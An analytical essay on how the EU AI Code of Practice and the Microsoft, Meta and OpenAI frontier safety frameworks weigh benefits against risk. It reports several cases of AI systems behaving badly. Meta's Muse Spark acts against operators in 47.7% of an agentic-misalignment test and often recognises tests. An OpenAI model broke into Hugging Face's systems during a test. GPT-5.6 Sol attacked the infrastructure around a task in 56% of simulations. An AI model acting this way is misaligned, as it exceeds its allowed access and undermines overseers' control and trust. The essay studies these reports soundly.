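The drafters received about 430 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 on the first draft. Some of the public criticism of the third draft, from March 2025, concerned which risks belonged on the compulsory list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the list left out discrimination and privacy, although the Act treats fundamental rights as part of systemic risk. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected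 in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the draft enshrined what it saw as two of the most problematic categories of risk. It welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria, which it said would make the process behind release decisions more transparent.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still found the final code too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. Members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant changes to it.

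### Can a signatory count benefits?

One argument for counting benefits rests on the word "acceptable", since people ordinarily accept a risk in return for something. Patients accept the risks of surgery because they expect to get better, and European law on medical devices uses the word in the same sense. The Code does not define the word and lets each signatory choose its criteria. It also requires signatories to take into account "at least" the information from the risk analysis when they determine whether a risk is acceptable, so they may consider other information too, which could include benefits.

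A signatory could also argue from proportionality, a general principle of EU law. According to the first two drafts, a proportionate rule must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and its burden must not be excessive in relation to that purpose. If the invented release has three safeguards and a risk of 1 in 80,000, just above its developer's limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer might say that giving up $50 billion of benefits over such a small difference is an excessive burden. This argument has some basis in the Code, whose stated objectives include supporting innovation and promoting the uptake of AI.

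However, Measure 4.1 requires criteria that ensure the *risk* is acceptable. Where the meaning of risk is in doubt, recital (i) refers readers to the AI Act's definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A cure for a disease changes neither the probability nor the severity of a cyberattack. The developer in the example would have a good reason to run a risk of 1 in 80,000, but the risk would be no smaller.

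The definition of "appropriate" also supports the stricter reading. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which makes it harder for a signatory to argue that the "appropriate" criteria the Code requires should take benefits into account. The definition matches the first two parts of the proportionality test in the drafts but omits the third, on excessive burdens, under which gains and losses would be compared. The omission may not have been deliberate, and general EU law still applies. Even so, it is difficult to see how a forecast of economic growth could be necessary for assessing or mitigating a systemic risk.

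Lawyers can also look at the purpose and history of the text. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on Commitment 8, uses the usual methods of interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the provision, and principles such as proportionality. The same methods can be applied to Measure 4.1. The ordinary meaning of "acceptable" is open, but most of the surrounding text favours the stricter reading. The purpose does too, because the signatories agree in recital (i) to interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The drafting history is the most direct evidence. The drafters once had a clause that let a cost-benefit analysis justify proceeding, but they left it out of the final text. They may have thought the clause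 unnecessary, but its removal more naturally suggests that they didn't want signatories to rely on such analyses.

The stricter reading therefore seems better for decisions about individual models. It is less convincing as a claim that benefits have no role at all, because somebody has to decide why a risk of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable and 1 in 10,000 is not. If AI models had no benefits, there would be no reason to accept either risk. Koessler and colleagues treat benefits as the key consideration in setting the limit, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the Code. Measure 4.1 does not clearly forbid a signatory from following their approach. The signatory could consider the benefits of AI in general when it writes its framework, then apply the resulting criteria to each model without considering benefits again.

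In practice, the readings then differ mostly in timing. The developer with a risk of 1 in 80,000 could not cite its $50 billion on the day of release, but it could have chosen a limit of 1 in 50,000 the year before. It would have had to justify that limit to the AI Office without knowing exactly which product the limit would allow. This gives some protection against motivated reasoning, though not much against a developer that sets a lenient limit from the start.

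Some benefits can count under either reading because they reduce the risk itself. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first. The Code lists the balance between offence and defence as a factor in systemic risk, so a signatory could argue that its model's defensive uses make a successful attack less likely, though it would need evidence that defenders will act in time. It could not make the same argument about medical discoveries unless they protected people against the harm in question, as a vaccine might.

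### Less room for the four specified risks

For most risks, a signatory that finds capability tiers unsuitable may use "other appropriate" acceptance criteria. For example, it is hard to define the level of capability at which the risk of a model infringing people's privacy becomes unacceptable, because the harm depends largely on who uses the model and with what data. A signatory could instead propose a criterion that compares the intrusion with the purpose it serves, as privacy law often does. On the more permissive reading, that would be a form of balancing.

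This option does not exist for weapons, loss of control, cyber offence or manipulation. For these risks, every signatory must define tiers based on capabilities, and a ratio of benefits to risks is not a capability. A developer may add "other suitable metrics" to a tier, but the glossary defines a tier as "a certain level of systemic risk", and a measure of a model's usefulness would be an odd way to describe that.

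A determined signatory still has one way to count benefits. It must use tiers, but it writes its own description of how it will use them. It could write that a model in the second-highest cyber tier is acceptable if the developer applies certain safeguards *and* expects large benefits. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, because the signatory must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable, and expecting large benefits does nothing to ensure that. Signatories therefore have less room to consider benefits for the four specified risks, which are also the risks most likely to involve a catastrophe.

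The second draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of the selected risks. In the final Code, non-discrimination is only one of the examples that signatories consider when they look for further risks, so a company that identifies a risk of discrimination may have more freedom to decide how much of that risk to accept.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 contains a different test, which compares a new model with an older "safe reference model". To qualify, the older model must either have passed the full assessment and have a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code was published. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the signatory must know enough about its design and safeguards.

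A new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. First, the signatory foresees no materially different way the harm could occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, no known difference between the two models, such as in their safeguards, could foreseeably make the new one materially more dangerous. Where the signatory is uncertain, it must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin.

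For such models, signatories may skip independent external evaluations and need not publish a summary of the Model Report. They still have to determine that the risks are acceptable, but they can reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. These lighter requirements make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model already on the market, but they will rarely help with a developer's most capable new model, which normally scores higher than its predecessors.

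Benefits are not part of this comparison, so a slightly more dangerous model does not qualify even if it is twice as useful, and a model can qualify without being useful at all. The test also differs from an ordinary marginal test, where a rival's model can serve as the baseline. Under Appendix 2, a developer needs access to the reference model's parameters and to everything else it would need for a full assessment, so a rival's closed model can almost never serve as the reference. A model that anyone can download might, if enough were known about how its maker built it.

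The test has two weaknesses. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference although nobody determined under the Code that its risk was acceptable. Second, risk can drift upward gradually, as with marginal tests. If each new model scored 2% above its reference and then became the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22% above the original. Signatories would have to argue at every step that the increase in risk was immaterial, and a careful signatory would keep comparing new models with the original, but Appendix 2 does not clearly require that comparison. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, Appendix 2 gives the signatory six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

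### Signatories and guidance in late 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the list, nor were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the sixteen companies that first made the Seoul commitments, nine had accepted the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the chapter has little practical effect on them.

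Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, they must demonstrate compliance by other means. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses those means. The AI Office could therefore ask Meta why it considers its risks acceptable, even though Meta never promised to write a justification under Measure 7.2.

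The AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the chapter itself states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

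The Commission does not seem to have issued guidance on what level of risk is acceptable or on whether benefits count, and it has not announced a revision of the Code on its main page. Guidance so far has focused on other parts of the Code. The October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is mainly about how companies should divide up responsibility for risk, and it covers the "reasoned and balanced approach" in less depth. The Commission has also reported on a workshop about the qualifications of external evaluators. In November 2024 the drafters asked the public what the risk tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging, but two years later each signatory still defines its own tiers. GovAI finds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

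Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena objects that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who have to justify their acceptance criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But the objection is fair when applied to benefits, because a company could have considered them when choosing its criteria without having to tell anyone. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

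The AI Office might not need a new Code to go further than that. In recital (i), signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office on the AI Act. The Office could use such guidance to state that benefits cannot offset the four specified risks, or to require any signatory that relies on benefits to say so in its Model Report.

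## The Microsoft and Meta frameworks

Microsoft and Meta signed the Seoul commitments, published their first safety frameworks in February 2025 and revised them in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) keeps most of the original procedure. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 and made substantial changes. Microsoft makes benefits a condition of release. Meta previously wrote that it would consider benefits for any model below its highest risk level, but it has since deleted that sentence.

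### From capability tests to a recommendation at Microsoft

Microsoft tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The 2025 version of its framework covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks such as AI research without human help. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in 2026, after the EU finalised the Code of Practice.

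Microsoft starts its assessment by screening models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs these benchmarks during and after training, before deployment, and at least every six months. It used to screen models that it expected to reach the frontier, plus any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It now screens every model covered by the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

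A model that shows frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to find everything it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and they allow for the resources that real attackers would have. They also consider what the model adds to the tools and information people already have, including models that anyone can download. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat this assessment at least every six months. It now does so only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because customers have gained the ability to fine-tune it.

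Assessors use the results to rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability, before any safeguards. On weapons, a model is medium if it gives some assistance to an expert with a doctorate trying to develop a known threat. It is high if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with an ordinary science or engineering education, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. Low and medium models may go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary rules. High and critical ones need further review and safeguards, after which Microsoft rates them again. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, it promises to pause development and deployment until mitigation methods improve. It repeats this promise in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

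The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then receive the test results with a recommendation for deployment. The recommendation has to make the case that the model is now at low or medium risk, that "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk", and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) contains the identical sentence on benefits.

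All three parts of the case must hold, so large benefits cannot compensate for a risk rating that is still high. Microsoft therefore sets a fixed limit on risk and weighs risks against benefits only below it. This also fits the stricter reading of the EU Code, because benefits are an additional requirement and never justify a risk above the limit.

However, the limit does not work equally well for all five capabilities. Microsoft has not defined risk levels for loss of control or manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for them and set acceptance criteria. Without defined levels, a model cannot fail the rating for either risk, so the comparison with benefits may be the main test left for both. Microsoft has signed the EU Code, which requires risk tiers for both.

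Advanced autonomy poses another problem because the dangerous ability is also what customers pay for. The framework rates a model high if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lower its weapons rating, but lowering its autonomy rating in a similar way would mean removing the coding ability itself. Read literally, the framework would keep such a model off the market whatever its benefits. Microsoft more likely intends monitoring and restricted access to lower the rating, since its assessment may include safeguards around the model, but it does not explain how they would do so.

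### What "marginal" does

Microsoft does not define "marginal benefits". It uses "marginal" elsewhere for the capability a model provides beyond existing tools, so the phrase most naturally means the benefits a release adds to what people can already get. This reading makes the test stricter than counting all of a model's benefits. With four safeguards, the hypothetical release from the earlier sections has an expected loss of $62.5 million and benefits of $50 billion. If competing products already provide 99.9% of those benefits, the marginal benefits are $50 million, which is less than the expected loss, so the release fails the test.

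The result changes if the risk is marginal too. The phrase "any residual risk" may cover only the risk the model adds, because Microsoft's assessors may already have subtracted the help people can get elsewhere when they rated the model. If rival models account for nine tenths of the risk and Microsoft leaves that part out, the expected loss falls to $6.25 million and the same release passes. Microsoft's wording does exclude the most lenient test, which would subtract rivals' contribution from the risk but not from the benefits.

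Microsoft gives no method for making the comparison. It does not choose a unit or a time period, or specify whose benefits count, so a generous reading could include Microsoft's own revenue. One side of the comparison is a rating such as "medium", which cannot be subtracted from a sum of money. The framework also leaves unclear whether a model that was low or medium from the start needs the comparison, because its appendix lets such models go ahead under ordinary rules.

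In practice, the condition probably serves mainly to prompt whoever writes the recommendation to cite a benefit. That person is already arguing for deployment, and most commercial models have some plausible benefit. The condition might still stop a release that adds almost nothing to existing products.

### What outsiders can see at Microsoft

Microsoft sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm and doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given harm. The Executive Officers or their delegates make the final decision, and must also judge whether the recommendation was a good-faith attempt to establish what the model can do and to mitigate its risks. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification, but not the recommendation or the comparison it contains.

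In 2026 Microsoft launched a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating under the framework, does not compare benefits with risk, and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes a trade-off in training, where the developers treated unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects in the same reward, weighted by the severity of the potential harm. This trade-off concerns which requests the model answers rather than whether the model should be released.

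Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, in the year to June 2026. These figures suggest that the company's wider review process is active, but they do not show outsiders how Microsoft weighed benefits in any particular case.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes and risk levels

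Meta starts by identifying the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then describes threat scenarios that could lead to each one and tests whether a model would contribute to any of them. For example, one outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta lists the model abilities that would make this possible, such as doing graduate-level biology and explaining technical material to non-experts, and designs tests for them.

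Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harms that build up gradually may therefore fall outside it, and Meta handles them through other processes. The 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has since added loss of control. For this risk, the outcome is the failure of a safeguard, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use, and Meta does not try to list the disasters that might follow.

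Meta assigns the model one of three risk levels. Meta (2025) used the same three, but with different tests and consequences:

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
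| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

Meta's new tests cover more models. In 2025, a model "uniquely enabled" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without it. If three companies each had a model that could guide someone through making a weapon, none would have been unique, so none would have been critical. Under the new wording, a model has only to be a material factor to "substantially contribute". Meta also changed how it judges whether an outcome is new. The 2025 baseline was all existing tools, which would include other companies' AI models. The baseline in 2026 is a world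 without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer say an outcome isn't new because a rival's model already makes it possible.

The new consequences are closer to the 2025 ones than their milder labels suggest, because both versions bar the release of a model that cannot be made safe. In 2025, "stop" meant stopping until Meta had found adequate safeguards, and "do not release" came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate. Under the new framework, Meta may deploy a model rated high or critical risk only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

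The wording on continued development is looser. The main text lets Meta continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but the table of risk levels requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Meta does not say whether these are the same standard. Meta also no longer says that it "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.

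### Where Meta counts benefits

In 2025 Meta promised to "take into account both potential risks and benefits" for models below the critical level. Benefits therefore could not offset risks at the critical level. They also could not justify releasing a model at the high level, because Meta's rule was not to release such models. They could still influence how Meta developed a model at the high level, or whether it released one at the moderate level.

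The sentence is missing from the 2026 version. Meta kept a section called "Benefits Assessment" almost word for word. In it, Meta writes that benefits are the reason to develop advanced AI and that considering them is important. The section contains no assessment or procedure for making one. Meta explains that benefits and risks emerge on different timescales, that the value of scientific research is extremely hard to quantify, and that even a revenue or productivity figure leaves room for judgement about how much it matters to society.

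The highest risk level still seems to override benefits. Meta's conditions for deploying high and critical models mention only safeguards and remaining risk, and don't let a large benefit make up for a missing safeguard. But this is now an inference, and someone inside Meta could argue that an "acceptable" risk during development depends on what the model is for. For models at moderate or lower risk, Meta notes that its final decision may consider "additional factors" outside the framework, which leaves plenty of room to consider benefits.

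Benefits also affect the choice of safeguards, much as they do in recital (f) of the EU Code. Meta wants safeguards that address significant risks without eliminating the intended benefits. In cybersecurity, where the same skills help attackers and defenders, Meta plans to study which side gains more from a capable model and to consider giving defenders special access.

Meta has long released models that anyone can download, and it treats openness as a benefit in its own right. Both versions of its framework argue that openness helps people understand and trust AI, and that risk is evaluated better when outsiders can inspect a model. The 2025 version also said that Meta intended to "continue to openly release models". The 2026 version drops that statement and mentions sharing model weights only where this is consistent with the framework. Neither version allows the benefits of openness to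 offset a higher risk. Meta tests models more rigorously before an open release, because attackers could retrain a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards.

### The Muse Spark decisions

Meta now has to publish a preparedness report for each major release, including its reasons for deployment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the model behind its assistant, Meta AI. Before safeguards were added, testers could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological threat scenario, so Meta rated the risk high. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model. Meta's stated reason for the release is the level of remaining risk, which it does not compare with the model's benefits.

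Two later releases followed the same pattern. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the risk as moderate or lower after safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the same rating and states, "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1".

The first report does contain figures for comparing lost benefits with reduced risk. Muse Spark on its own refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Inside Meta AI, with extra defences, it refused 30.3% in the faster of its two modes and 17.6% in the slower one. With the same change, the success rate of attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks fell only from 9.0% to 8.2%. A developer can therefore measure some lost benefits and compare them with the risk removed. These figures do not prove that the lost benefits outweigh the reduction in risk, because they come from different tests and the defences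 have other purposes.

Meta sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but unlike Microsoft it publishes some numerical acceptance criteria for test scores. For models above the moderate level, one test uses questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. The system running Muse Spark scored 98.0% without attacks. The 40% threshold is lenient, since a system could pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack.

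Meta also limits the rate of harmful actions in a test called Agentic Misalignment, which places a model in situations where it might act against its operators. Once a model has reached certain capabilities, Meta accepts a rate of up to 50%. Muse Spark's rate was 47.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta published this limit on 8 April 2026, the same day it announced the results of its pre-deployment tests on Muse Spark, so it could have known the score when it chose the limit. Fixing criteria in advance is supposed to prevent this. There is no evidence that Meta picked the limit to fit the score. Meta calls the number illustrative and notes that Meta AI does not yet use the model in this way.

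Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk make the decision, whereas the 2025 version of the framework mentioned only "a leadership team". One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director also runs the risk assessments. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but their reports go to the same two people and an internal governance team.

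Outsiders can check part of Meta's risk estimate. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved four of six hard exercises at least once but could not complete a full attack, which fits Meta's rating of the cyber risk as moderate or lower. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta put off a full assessment of one of its three chemical and biological outcomes, the development of novel weapons by skilled groups, because it was releasing the model only inside its own products. It thought the risk there might be similar.

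### Criticisms and the companies' answers

Independent assessors mostly criticise frameworks across the industry for being vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many elements were missing or under-specified. Those scores predate both 2026 revisions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the assessors ask OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. The same request would apply at least as strongly to Microsoft, whose levels depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

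Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. This is a fair reason not to invent a probability, but a weaker reason to omit test scores like those Meta now publishes, since Microsoft could revise its scores as its evaluations improve. Meta argued in 2025 that the science could not yet provide definitive measures of how much a model helps an attacker, but it published example scores a year later.

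Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". This description is accurate for the range of risks, the tests that trigger safeguards, and the published reports. It is harder to defend for the critical level, where Meta removed a plain promise to stop and did not define "acceptable".

Neither company gives a good reason for saying so little about benefits. Meta is right that nobody can reliably estimate the value of future research, but the FDA did not need such an estimate to explain why one less day in hospital did not justify the surgery for the heart monitor. Microsoft could publish a similar paragraph with each model, naming the benefits it counted, the existing products it compared them with, and the risk it thought the benefits outweighed.

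## The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks

OpenAI releases its most capable models once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and xAI has set pass marks on particular tests. None of these approaches requires a comparison with benefits, as Microsoft's does, though benefits can still affect each decision less visibly.

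In late 2026 OpenAI was still using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's latest Frontier Safety Framework was version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, and xAI's latest framework was from 30 June 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous capabilities the framework describes. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU Code, but OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

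### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The possible $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier sections' hypothetical release far exceeds this threshold. The definition covers the size of a harm but not its likelihood, so a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1 million chance of the same catastrophe are both risks of severe harm.

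OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
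| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria, based partly on Meta's. In 2025 it removed persuasion, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Manipulation is one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks, so OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it separately.

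A model at OpenAI's High capability level needs security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had. The framework makes no exception for very beneficial models, so the halt is the closest thing it has to a red line. But OpenAI can lift the halt by specifying the safeguards itself, without outside approval.

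The biology threshold measures how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021. This is a test of marginal risk with a fixed baseline, so the baseline does not rise as newer tools are released.

### Sufficient for what?

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow and how well the safeguards work, but the listed factors do not include benefits. It also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other developers that have crossed the same thresholds.

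The last item reintroduces the moving baseline. Suppose a model reaches the High level in biology because it helps novices far more than any tool from 2021. If three rivals already offer the same help with weak safeguards, the model still counts as High, but the group can take those rivals into account when it decides how strong OpenAI's safeguards need to be.

Qualifying "minimise" with "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop before it has reduced the risk as far as possible, but the framework does not specify at what point. Under ALARP, an employer may stop when the cost of the next safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. OpenAI promises to identify a way of measuring each safeguard and a threshold it must meet, but the framework contains no such thresholds, only examples of useful evidence, such as how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered way round its safeguards.

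A company that stops short of the lowest possible risk usually does so because more safeguards would cost money, cause delay or make the model less useful. The word "sufficiently" therefore implies that OpenAI gives some weight to benefits. OpenAI comes closest to stating this in the framework when it asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. Elsewhere, it openly gives benefits as the reason for building such models. It begins its discussion of biology with discoveries and cures, and its discussion of cybersecurity with the protection of vulnerable systems.

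OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under the framework, an executive could accept more risk from a more valuable model without having to record how they weighed the risk against the value, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

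*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right for High models, where two careful committees could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without either breaking a rule.

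### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then change the level of safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it:

- assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
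- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Suppose OpenAI normally requires a model to withstand 98% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that withstands 50%. Most of the people OpenAI turns away can get help from the rival's model instead, so the strict requirement protects few people. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its requirement to 60%.

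Whether OpenAI could do so depends mainly on the condition about overall risk. A second model with leaky safeguards gives an attacker more chances, especially if the two models fail on different questions, so the move to 60% would add some risk. OpenAI would have to argue that the added risk is not "meaningful", a word it does not define. For loss of control, this argument should nearly always fail, because the risk from a rival's model adds to the risk from OpenAI's own. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and loss of control, so OpenAI would have to make that distinction itself.

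The requirement to stay ahead of the rival sets a floor. If a third company had the same clause, it could go down to 55%, but not below the original 50%. Clauses like this therefore can't cause an endless race to the bottom by themselves, but they can bring every developer close to the least careful one, which may have no safety framework at all.

The clause does not mention benefits, but it makes little sense without them. OpenAI would want to relax strict safeguards only because they refuse legitimate requests, cost money or drive customers to the rival. Without these drawbacks, it could keep the safeguards even when they achieved little. OpenAI would be weighing these drawbacks against a small increase in risk, but its public acknowledgement does not have to include them. Anthropic also ties some of its commitments to competitors' conduct, though on different terms.

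### GPT-6 Astra from threshold to release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to the cybersecurity capabilities of Astra, its first Critical model. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met that level.

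OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

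At this point the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but apparently did not. It paused part of the work rather than all of it. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI had stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. After 7 August it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of these workloads and the largest planned training run were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August.

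Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI may have written an internal standard for Critical models before resuming each piece of work, and the framework does not require it to publish one. Its announcements describe the new safeguards in some detail but don't give a general standard that an outsider could compare the safeguards with.

The safeguards cover two dangers, one of which is that someone misuses the model. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky and reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders planned for later.

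The other danger is that the model itself does something unauthorised. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also runs monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop it if necessary.

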